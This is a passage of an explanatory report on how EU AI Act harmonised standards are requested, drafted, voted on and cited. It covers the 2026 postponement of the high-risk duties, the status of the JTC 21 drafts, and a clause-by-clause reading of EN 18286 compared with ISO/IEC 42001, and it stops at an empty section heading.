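# AI safety standards, ethical requirements and test scenarios, and the bodies that write, run and supervise them

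## From a legal duty to a test result: the background

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard is a document in which the members of a recognised body set out agreed requirements or methods for building, checking or running AI systems. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards matter to AI policy because legislators usually write in general terms. A statute may require an AI system to be accurate and open to human oversight without specifying what an engineer should measure or how much error is too much.

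In the European Union (EU), several organisations share the work of turning a legal duty into a test result. Legislators set the duty. Standards bodies translate it into technical requirements and describe test methods. The manufacturer or an outside organisation then assesses the product, and public authorities supervise both the products on sale and the outside assessors. The EU had regulated toys, machinery and gas appliances this way for decades before it applied the system to AI. As the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, regulators around the world have mostly responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

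### A toy as an example

A plush rabbit with plastic eyes, made for two-year-olds, must comply with the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, which a new regulation will replace on 1 August 2030. Under the directive, toys for children under 36 months, and any parts that come off them, must be too big to swallow or inhale. This legal duty describes a result but gives no diameter and no figure for how hard a child pulls. The European Commission's *Toy safety* page explains that the European standards organisations supply this kind of technical detail.

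The detailed rules for the rabbit are in a standard called EN 71-1, which contains both requirements and test methods for the mechanical and physical properties of toys, according to *What is BS EN 71‑1*, a page by BSI, the British national standards body. A technician grips the rabbit's eye with special pliers, then twists and pulls it in all directions, a procedure described in *Determination of torque according to EN71-1 §8.3* by Centexbel, a Belgian testing laboratory. The pulling force is 50 newtons for parts up to 6 millimetres across and 90 newtons, about the weight of nine litres of water, for larger ones, according to SGS's *International Safety Standards Reference Guide for Toys and Premiums*. Anything that comes loose goes into the small parts cylinder, whose dimensions imitate a young child's throat. The rabbit fails if the piece fits completely inside, in any orientation and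 without squeezing, according to Centexbel.

A test scenario is a specified situation of this kind, with its inputs, conditions and pass criterion. The result covers only that situation. A European Commission document on the standard applies the cylinder rule to components that come off during the specified tests, so a pass means that no small part came off under the test forces. One may still come off if a child pulls harder or a seam is worn.

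Conformity assessment is the wider procedure that shows whether a product meets its requirements. A toymaker can carry it out alone by using the European standards, a form of internal control, or can turn to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The notified body examines the toy and, if satisfied, issues a type-examination certificate. The certificate records the body's conclusion, and the test supplies some of the evidence for it. A national notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. It may draw on accreditation, in which a national accreditation body formally confirms that an assessor or laboratory is competent. The CE marking on the rabbit's label is the manufacturer's own declaration that the toy satisfies the law, and does not show that anyone outside the company has checked the toy.

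A toymaker might sincerely sign an ethical guideline to respect children's dignity or never exploit a child's trust, but a laboratory cannot return a pass or a fail until someone has decided what conduct would count as a breach. Toy manufacturers' and retailers' associations have also signed voluntary safety agreements with the Commission, which fall between ethical guidelines and testable requirements.

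Authorities keep checking products after they go on sale. Toys were the second most notified products in the EU's rapid alert system in 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Toy safety* page, even though every toy on the market must carry the CE marking. The ranking partly reflects how closely inspectors look at toys, but it also shows that a declaration of conformity does not guarantee that a toy is safe.

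### Laws for the aims, standards for the detail

European legislators once wrote technical specifications into law, product by product. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* calls this the Old Approach and notes that it still applies to cars, food and cosmetics. National governments endorsed a "new approach" to product rules in the Council of the EU's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (1985). Legislation would state only the essential requirements a product must meet, and standards organisations would write the specifications. These would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the law.

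A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation, anyone who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. A manufacturer may use another technical solution but must prove that it satisfies the law.

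The choice can be expensive. Under the new toy regulation, whose articles appear in Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*, a manufacturer can check its own production if it has applied cited standards covering all the relevant safety requirements, but must go to a notified body if it has applied them only in part. EN 71-1 is not legally mandatory, but a small toymaker may not notice the difference, which may be why Centexbel calls it "mandatory".

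The 1985 resolution required that standards offer a guarantee of quality and that public authorities keep their responsibility for safety. A member state could therefore pull a dangerous product from the market even if it came with valid proof of conformity. It then had to tell the Commission whether the manufacturer had departed from the requirements, had applied the standard incorrectly, or had followed a deficient standard. The Commission could withdraw a deficient standard from the published list. Governments thus recognized from the start that a product could pass the right test and still be unsafe because the test was poor.

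In the resolution, the Council of the EU also asked for essential requirements precise enough for certification bodies to apply directly where no standard existed, an instruction that is relevant to AI.

### The organisations that write the standards

The EU recognises three standards organisations: CEN for general matters, CENELEC for electrotechnical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC are non-profit associations with 43 national members in 34 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*. These members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, and they take the final decisions, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC*. An expert who wants to help draft a standard normally joins through one of them. ETSI, by contrast, has more than 950 member organisations from over 60 countries, which take part in the work directly, according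 to ETSI's *About us*.

CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* defines a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. When CEN or CENELEC publishes one, every national member must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard, so a manufacturer deals with one standard instead of 34. About 30% of these standards began with a request from the Commission. Industry and other interested parties initiated most of the rest, which have no basis in an EU statute.

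The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work at the international level. CEN works with ISO under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC works with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement, so European bodies can adopt international standards instead of writing new ones. ISO and IEC have a joint committee for AI called SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes the committee's programme as covering the entire AI ecosystem. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a European counterpart, JTC 21, which drafts the standards for the EU's AI law.

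International standards do not always fit that law. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps an organisation set up a management system for AI. The EU requires a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, checking, changing and monitoring products. The European Commission found that the international standard's goals and definitions did not match this requirement, and asked for a new European standard.

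### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer, such as an employer or a bank, uses the system in its work and has lighter duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Most systems fall into the lowest level, for which the Act adds no specific product requirements.

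At the top are nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, added in 2026, covers AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It can also cover general image generators, which a provider may not market if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing. Even a prohibition can therefore require testing, because someone has to try the system to find out whether it meets those conditions.

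Standards writers work mainly on high-risk systems. An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, among them CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, with an exception for systems that pose no significant risk. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on toys. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires third-party assessment. If the plush rabbit had a motor, and AI to stop the motor before it pinched a finger, that AI would be a safety component. AI that only made the rabbit more convenient to use would not be one, unless its failure could endanger someone. Machinery used to be covered in the same way, but since 2026 the Commission has had to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law instead.

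For high-risk systems, the Act demands the following of providers:

- **Article 9, risk management:** identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** train, validate and test the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases in them.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** draw up a file from which authorities and notified bodies can judge compliance.
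- **Article 12, record-keeping:** build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically.
- **Article 13, transparency:** give deployers instructions that state what the system can do and where its limits lie.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it.
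- **Article 17, quality management:** run documented procedures for design, testing, changes and monitoring after sale.

Articles 9 to 15 concern the system, while Article 17 concerns the organisation behind it. The Commission has requested standards on all of these subjects except technical documentation, which has no separate entry on its list, and has added one on conformity assessment. These standards are harder to draft than those for toy safety. A laboratory can check a toy against a metal model the size of a child's throat, but there is no comparable object for checking whether data is "sufficiently representative" or a level of accuracy is "appropriate".

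Below the high-risk level, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial.

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models outside this ladder, in a separate chapter, according to their capabilities. These models can perform many different tasks, and they include the large language models behind OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini products. Because such a model has no single intended task, much of the checking consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another developer's language model, the developer is responsible for the model and the company is responsible for the high-risk tool.

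### The timetable and the postponement of 2026

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
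| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking duty for generative systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

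In 2026, legislators postponed the last two dates. Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for products by 12.

Recital 2 of the regulation gives two reasons. The standards were late, and so were the national structures for governance and conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament and Council, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Recital 40 adds that common specifications were not available either. These are technical requirements the Commission may adopt itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing.

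The explanation is hard to reconcile with the principle that standards are voluntary. If the legal text had been precise enough to apply directly, as governments wanted in 1985, providers could have started without standards. The recitals cite higher costs and the risk that countries would interpret the rules differently, but do not call starting without standards impossible. Even on this milder reading, legislators judged that the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 were not workable enough on their own to keep the original date.

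The new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the standards are ready. By October 2026, one of the requested standards, on quality management systems, had appeared, and the European Parliament briefing listed the rest as still under development.

The delay also affects systems that reach the market before the new dates. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a type and model before then, it may keep supplying that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on the market in its original form. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

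## How a European AI standard is commissioned, drafted and given legal effect

EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to go from a Commission request to legal effect, which took nearly three and a half years. The European Commission decides which standards to request and, later, whether to cite the finished standards in the Official Journal. Private organisations control the stage in between, when experts write the text and national standards bodies vote on it. Most of the requested AI standards were still at that stage in October 2026.

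### The request and its acceptance

The Commission publishes its priorities for European standards in an annual programme, and the 2026 draft lists 34 actions. *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a CEN-CENELEC training course for new committee officers, describes the programme as the basis for standardisation requests. A request is a formal Commission decision in two parts. One sets the deadline, the reporting duties and an expiry date, and the other lists the standards the Commission wants and what they must contain. CEN and CENELEC may write an AI standard that the Commission did not request, but the Commission can cite only standards that answer a request, so a provider who followed the unrequested standard would gain no presumption of conformity.

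The standards organisations can influence a request while the Commission is still drafting it. They form a temporary group of national delegates, committee experts and partner organisations, which flags anything that could make the work unfeasible. CEN-CENELEC staff turn the group's concerns into a checklist, and the Commission replies before it finalises the text. After that, CEN and CENELEC can only accept or refuse. CEN-CENELEC warns that they cannot accept on condition that the Commission funds the work or later moves the deadline, and that acceptance commits them to deliver on time. The Commission pays for some of the work, and its *General FAQ* mentions several grants for the AI standards, but the organisations may have to accept a request before they know whether they will receive a grant.

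National members vote on whether to accept a request. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), CEN accepts it if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. If the standards bodies of all 34 countries voted, at least 19 would have to vote yes, and a few populous countries could still block the request together. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes cast and 71% of the weighted votes. Both organisations also separately count the votes of a core group, which they call "blue-type" members. If the two counts conflict and the members cannot resolve this by discussion, the core group's votes decide.

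### Two requests for AI standards

The Commission made its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, worked from a legislative proposal whose wording could still change. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays.

The European Commission then replaced the request with a new one, C(2025)3871, its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request kept the same ten subjects and aligned the detailed requirements with the final law. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for the standards, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC also had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan and the standards were due at almost the same time. They had not finished any of the standards by the deadline.

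A request stays in force after a missed deadline until it expires, and this one expires on 28 February 2027. CEN-CENELEC tells its officers that after that date there is no legal framework for offering the standards to the Commission. Only a new request can extend the period, and this "is not a quick exercise", according to the training slides.

The 2025 request also sets general rules for the standards' content. Where applicable, a standard must include testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. It must also take account of the state of the art. The Commission defines this as accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. A standard must not contradict the AI Act's definitions.

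Each standard also needs an Annex Z, which links its clauses to the Act's requirements and identifies any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. This matters to providers because the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard covers half of an article, a provider who follows it must still prove compliance with the other half by other means.

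### Drafting under observation

CEN and CENELEC take on a new project only if at least five national members commit to participating. The committee's working groups then write the text. During this "standstill" period, national members may not publish a national standard that could prejudice the European one, with narrow exceptions. If the risk management standard is late, for example, the French or German standards body generally cannot publish its own in the meantime.

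European Commission officials follow the drafting as observers in JTC 21. In February 2026 the Commission described their role to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and had opened an inquiry into the AI standards. Seven officials had registered, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and write none of the text. The Commission considers that it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as a standard matches the law and the drafters follow the required procedure.

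This close attention partly reflects a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts. It is also meant to catch quality problems earlier. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards, such problems often came to light only once a standard was up for citation, and the standard was then rejected or revised again.

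### The February 2025 review

In February 2025, 21 months after the first request, the Commission reviewed all the AI drafts at once. About a dozen officials took part, from its digital policy department and from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. They worked from a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for assessing harmonised standards. Its criteria include the following:

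- The requirements are coherent with EU law and do not interpret it or repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

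A clause that requires the provider of a CV-sorting tool to test it "thoroughly" would not be clear enough, because one provider could test with fifty CVs and another with fifty thousand, and both could claim to have followed the standard. A test is reproducible if a second team that repeats it under the same conditions gets the same result, within a stated margin.

The last criterion fits EN 18286 poorly because the standard is about how a provider organises its work. But Article 17 of the Act places that duty on the provider, so a standard supporting the article almost has to cover it.

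The reviewers found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards interact. The European Commission did not tell the Ombudsman whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed, but given the checklist, it seems more likely that the reviewers found them too vague.

How the standards interact matters because the 2025 request calls for a single system covering all the requirements. Under the request, a clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering the legal requirements addressed there. If one draft relies on another for a test method, a delay or gap in the second leaves the first incomplete.

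The review gave the drafters a clearer idea of what the Commission expected and gave the officials practice for the final assessments. It also came very late. The Commission was still finding faults in the drafts' basic structure 18 months before the Annex III duties were originally due to start.

JTC 21 could not save time on quality management by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's.

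### Public enquiry and the national votes

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC send it to their national members for public enquiry, with the prefix "prEN" before its number. Anyone with an interest can comment, and the members vote on the draft. In the ordinary procedure, the committee then revises the text in response to the comments, and the members vote again on the final version, in a ballot called the formal vote. The internal regulations call for every effort to reach unanimity. If a vote is needed, the thresholds are the same as for accepting a request. If the standard is approved, a member that voted against it must normally still adopt it.

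A draft can fail at the enquiry, go back for rewriting because of comments, or fail at the formal vote. In CEN, members representing more than 35% of the voting countries' population can block a draft even if most other members support it.

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to enter public enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

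### From publication to citation

Publication of EN 18286 does not by itself give providers a presumption of conformity, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, declared that "This standard changes everything". The Commission must first assess whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover and complies with the request. It planned to assess the AI standards with its own staff and the same checklist as in February 2025. If a standard falls short, the Commission can withhold citation.

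EN 18286 passed this assessment. Its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, three months after the standard's approval, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert records the date and lists EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, as the source for the decision. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a Spanish trade report from Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

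It is hard to judge from one case how demanding the Commission's assessment is. The Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and concluded that standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. Her finding concerns the Commission's administration and does not establish whether a particular standard is technically sound.

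A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard if it believes the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission, which approved the standard in the first place, then decides whether to keep the reference, keep it with a restriction, or withdraw it. A consumer group or a competitor cannot object under this procedure and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

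### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the request's deadline had passed, no AI standard had reached public enquiry, and the Commission was urging CEN and CENELEC to act. Their technical boards, which oversee the committees, met from 14 to 16 October and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures.

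The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry. The boards also shortened the end of the procedure by having CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish the standard after a positive enquiry vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication.

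Critics can object that dropping the formal vote weakens the consensus that gives a standard its authority. National bodies agree to adopt standards they voted against partly because they had a chance to change the text first. Without the formal vote, a body that supports a draft but finds a serious mistake in it must either vote against the whole draft at the enquiry or vote in favour and see the mistake published. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies can rely on the faulty clause until a corrected version replaces it or the Commission restricts the citation. The small drafting group raises a related concern, since most working-group members see the text only after a few colleagues have made the main choices.

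CEN-CENELEC replied that the process remained open. It said the working groups would still see every draft, all national members and stakeholders could still take part in the enquiry, and the boards had consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. It called the measures temporary and a balance between timely delivery and consensus.

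The reply makes a stronger case that people outside the drafting group have access to the drafts than that they can influence them. They can still read the drafts and comment on them, but comments held over for the next version do not improve the first. A negative enquiry vote and the Commission's assessment remain safeguards against a bad draft, but both are poorly suited to correcting a single clause. On the other hand, the ordinary procedure had already missed its deadline, and a standard that arrives after the legal duties begin is of little use to a provider who has to comply on the first day.

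CEN and CENELEC have since decided to make a version of the shortcut permanent. From the first quarter of 2027, direct publication after a positive enquiry will be the default for all European standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. The general rule is stricter than the AI package in one respect. The committee must consider all the comments before publication, and members must hold a formal vote on any technical changes it makes. But if the committee gives no instructions within six weeks of a positive enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's management centre will publish the standard.

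### When the Commission may write the requirements itself

If standardisation fails, the Commission can adopt common specifications. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists several grounds for doing so in a recital, including standards that do not comply with the request, standards that deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and delays in adopting an appropriate standard.

The delay was clear from 31 August 2025. Under the same recital, however, the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused a delay before considering common specifications. The Commission had itself described the subjects as "technically complex and novel" in its 2025 request, which made it harder to blame the delay simply on the standards organisations.

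In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It valued the standards process for combining the state of the art with the agreement of industry and civil society, and wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. It was considering other ways to help providers, such as guidance to fill the gaps, and noted that any alternative would have to be ready before the legal duties applied. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

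Capacity is probably also a factor. The Commission concluded from the February 2025 review that it had the expertise to assess the drafts, but developing a test method is harder than assessing one, and there were ten subjects to cover. Guidance would be quicker to write but less useful to providers, because it could explain the law but not give them a presumption of conformity.

The argument for common specifications is that they would put a public institution in charge of rules with legal effect and would not need dozens of national bodies to agree. But officials might write requirements that engineers found unworkable, and companies might stop giving time to a committee whose work the Commission was about to replace. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council relieved the immediate pressure by postponing the high-risk duties.

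### Where the remaining drafts stand

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, went to national members for enquiry in May 2026, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. The logging and cybersecurity drafts had probably reached enquiry by the summer as well. Their Slovenian editions are dated 1 July 2026 in iTeh Standards' online catalogue entries, *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026), and the Slovenian edition of the quality management draft came out two months after its enquiry opened, judging by iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

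For the other six subjects, the latest information is still the European Parliament's briefing of October 2026.

| Subject of the request | Standard or draft | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved 12 July 2026; cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In enquiry from May 2026 |
| Record-keeping (logging) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft dated July 2026, probably in enquiry |
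| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft dated July 2026, probably in enquiry |
| Data governance and quality | – | Under development in October 2026 |
| Transparency | – | Under development in October 2026 |
| Human oversight | – | Under development in October 2026 |
| Accuracy | – | Under development in October 2026 |
| Robustness | – | Under development in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | – | Under development in October 2026 |

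JTC 21 is also preparing supporting documents. One is prEN 18288, a draft classification of computer-vision tasks, which CYS, the Cypriot standards body, listed among its public enquiries with the date 6 July 2026.

The request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves little time. If the risk management draft takes as long as EN 18286 did from the opening of enquiry to approval, it will be approved in January or February 2027. Skipping the formal vote could speed this up, but a negative enquiry vote would almost certainly delay approval past the expiry date. Drafts that reach enquiry later have even less time.

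The Commission can issue another request and may well have to. Last time, it issued the replacement nine months after the report of serious delays. If it waited until the current request expired and then took another nine months, the new request would arrive at the end of November 2027, days before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

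## What the AI standards require

EN 18286 governs how a provider organises its work. Other standards, most of them still drafts, set requirements for the AI system itself, such as those on logging and accuracy. In the drafts published so far, JTC 21 usually lets the provider decide what is good enough but requires it to record and justify that decision.

### How the parts fit together

JTC 21 has renumbered parts of the set, so the numbers in older guides may be out of date. An early plan put logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1, and accuracy and robustness in another, prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency and Part 3 covered human oversight, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5. The German standards body DIN gives both projects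 a start date of 4 August 2026 on its page *AI trustworthiness framework*.

| Standard or draft | Article of the AI Act | The provider's task |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | 17 | Run documented procedures for design, testing, changes and monitoring |
| prEN 18228, risk management | 9 | Identify hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk, reduce risks and keep a file |
| prEN 18284, datasets | 10 | Assess whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct |
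| prEN 18283, bias | 10, through prEN 18284 | Look for bias in data and systems and deal with it |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | 12 | Build the system to record events automatically |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | 13 | Tell deployers what the system can do and where its limits lie |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | 14 | Enable people to monitor, override and stop the system |
| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | 15 | Test how often the system is right |
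| prEN 18229-5, robustness | 15 | Keep the system working despite errors and faults |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 15 | Protect the system against attacks |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Assessment procedures | Supply evidence that the requirements are met |

The split has let some subjects move ahead of others. The logging draft went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, and DIN took comments on the human oversight draft until 7 October. Work on accuracy and robustness, where a pass mark matters most, is further behind, although JTC 21 can presumably reuse text from the earlier joint draft.

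The drafts also depend on one another through normative references, which make another document's content part of the requirements. The logging draft has a normative reference to the risk management draft, which itself has one to prEN 18229-1 under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Part 1 now covers only logging, so unless JTC 21 updates the reference, a provider following the risk management standard would no longer find transparency or human oversight there. EN 18286 had no normative references at the enquiry stage, which may help explain why it could be published first.

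Several supporting standards supply technical methods. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging, ISO/IEC 23282 covers evaluating language-processing systems, and prEN 18281 covers evaluating computer vision systems. Some of these will have no Annex Z and no citation, so a provider may need them in practice without directly gaining a presumption of conformity from them.

### EN 18286, clause by clause

CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a CV-sorting tool that rejects qualified applicants because of their age lacks quality even if the recruiter using it is satisfied.

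The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The clause numbers below are from the enquiry draft, and some differ in the final text.

| Clause | What the provider must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Identify the legal requirements, decide which AI systems to cover and choose how to comply | A written compliance strategy and documentation for auditors |
| 5. Management responsibility | Set a quality policy and assign responsibilities | The policy and a description of roles and authority |
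| 6. Planning | Set verifiable quality objectives and plan for weaknesses in the management system | The objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide competent staff, resources and channels to the authorities | Proof of competence and communication procedures |
| 8. Product realization | Turn legal requirements into system requirements, manage data and test the system | Specifications, test plans, results and technical documentation |
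| 9. Operation and control | Control suppliers and changes, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Supplier evaluations, monitoring plans and incident files |
| 10. Performance evaluation | Review the management system at planned intervals | Review records, including the changes decided on |

Under Clause 4, the provider can comply with each requirement for the system by using cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, or its own technical solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify its measures and supply objective evidence that they meet the requirement. CEN-CENELEC gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that bases its own technical solution on a detailed risk assessment. Until the Commission cites more standards, anyone preparing for Articles 9 to 15 has to work in much the same way.

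Much of the evidence about the system comes from clause 8. The provider must write system requirements that are complete, unambiguous, consistent and verifiable. It then verifies that the system meets its specifications and validates that the system can meet the requirements for its intended purpose. A CV-sorting tool tested on applications from software engineers could pass verification but fail validation if its purpose is to help hospitals hire nurses.

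The draft also requires the provider to control what it buys, and the provider remains responsible for any task it outsources. If it builds the tool on another company's language model, it must document how it evaluates the supplier and keep the model "within the control" of its own quality management system. This could be difficult for a small company, which can evaluate a large developer's model but has little power to change how the developer trains or updates it.

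A provider can plan some changes in advance, which is useful for systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider describes the expected changes in the technical documentation, along with the test methods and limits it will use to accept them. If the initial conformity assessment covers these planned changes, they do not count as a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

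After a serious incident, the provider investigates whether its system caused it. Once the provider finds a causal link, or considers one reasonably plausible, it must report the incident immediately. The deadline is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The enquiry draft says a provider "should consider" consulting people whose fundamental rights the system may affect. An example for recruitment tools calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives, but an example does not create a requirement. Environmental measures are also recommendations, and a confidential channel for staff to report concerns is only a possibility. An assessor could therefore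 find that a provider conforms to the draft even if the provider had never spoken to a job applicant.

### What EN 18286 does not cover

Annex ZA of EN 18286, its Annex Z for the AI Act, limits what a provider gains by following the standard. In the enquiry draft, the annex covers Article 72, on monitoring after sale, and almost all of Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain. It covers only the first sentence of the first paragraph of Article 11, on technical documentation.

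The annex does not list Articles 9, 10 or 12 to 15 among the requirements that EN 18286 covers. The provider must have a strategy for complying with them, but having one creates no presumption that the system is accurate, secure or open to human oversight. For the part of Article 17 that calls for a risk management system, the presumption applies only if the provider uses one that complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 does not explain in detail how to build such a system.

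Article 17(2) makes the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, as long as the level of protection does not fall. The draft's introduction also allows for the provider's size, but the annex marks Article 17(2) as "Not covered". A start-up that simplifies its procedures therefore gets no presumption that it did so lawfully, and would have to defend its choices to a notified body or an authority.

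### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

Many companies had hoped to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, to comply with Article 17. In May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully align with the final Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

One problem was that ISO's management system standards and the AI Act define risk differently. The ISO standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, and an organisation following them looks at how uncertainty could affect its own objectives. Under the AI Act, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A recruitment company might consider discrimination a small business risk because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason and so rarely sue. But not knowing the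 reason makes the harm to applicants worse, because they cannot challenge a decision they do not understand.

ISO/IEC 42001 helps any organisation that develops or uses AI to manage it according to the organisation's own policies and objectives, whereas Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to ensure that particular products comply with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how AI systems affect individuals and society, but these assessments are part of a system for managing the organisation. A certificate for that system does not establish that any one product meets Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

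A table in the enquiry draft compares its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. It lists no counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for clause 9, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents. But JTC 21 adapted several passages on management and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001 and copied one on documenting failures word for word. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore reuse part of its work, but it still has to cover the duties that the Act imposes on providers.

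### Managing risks to people

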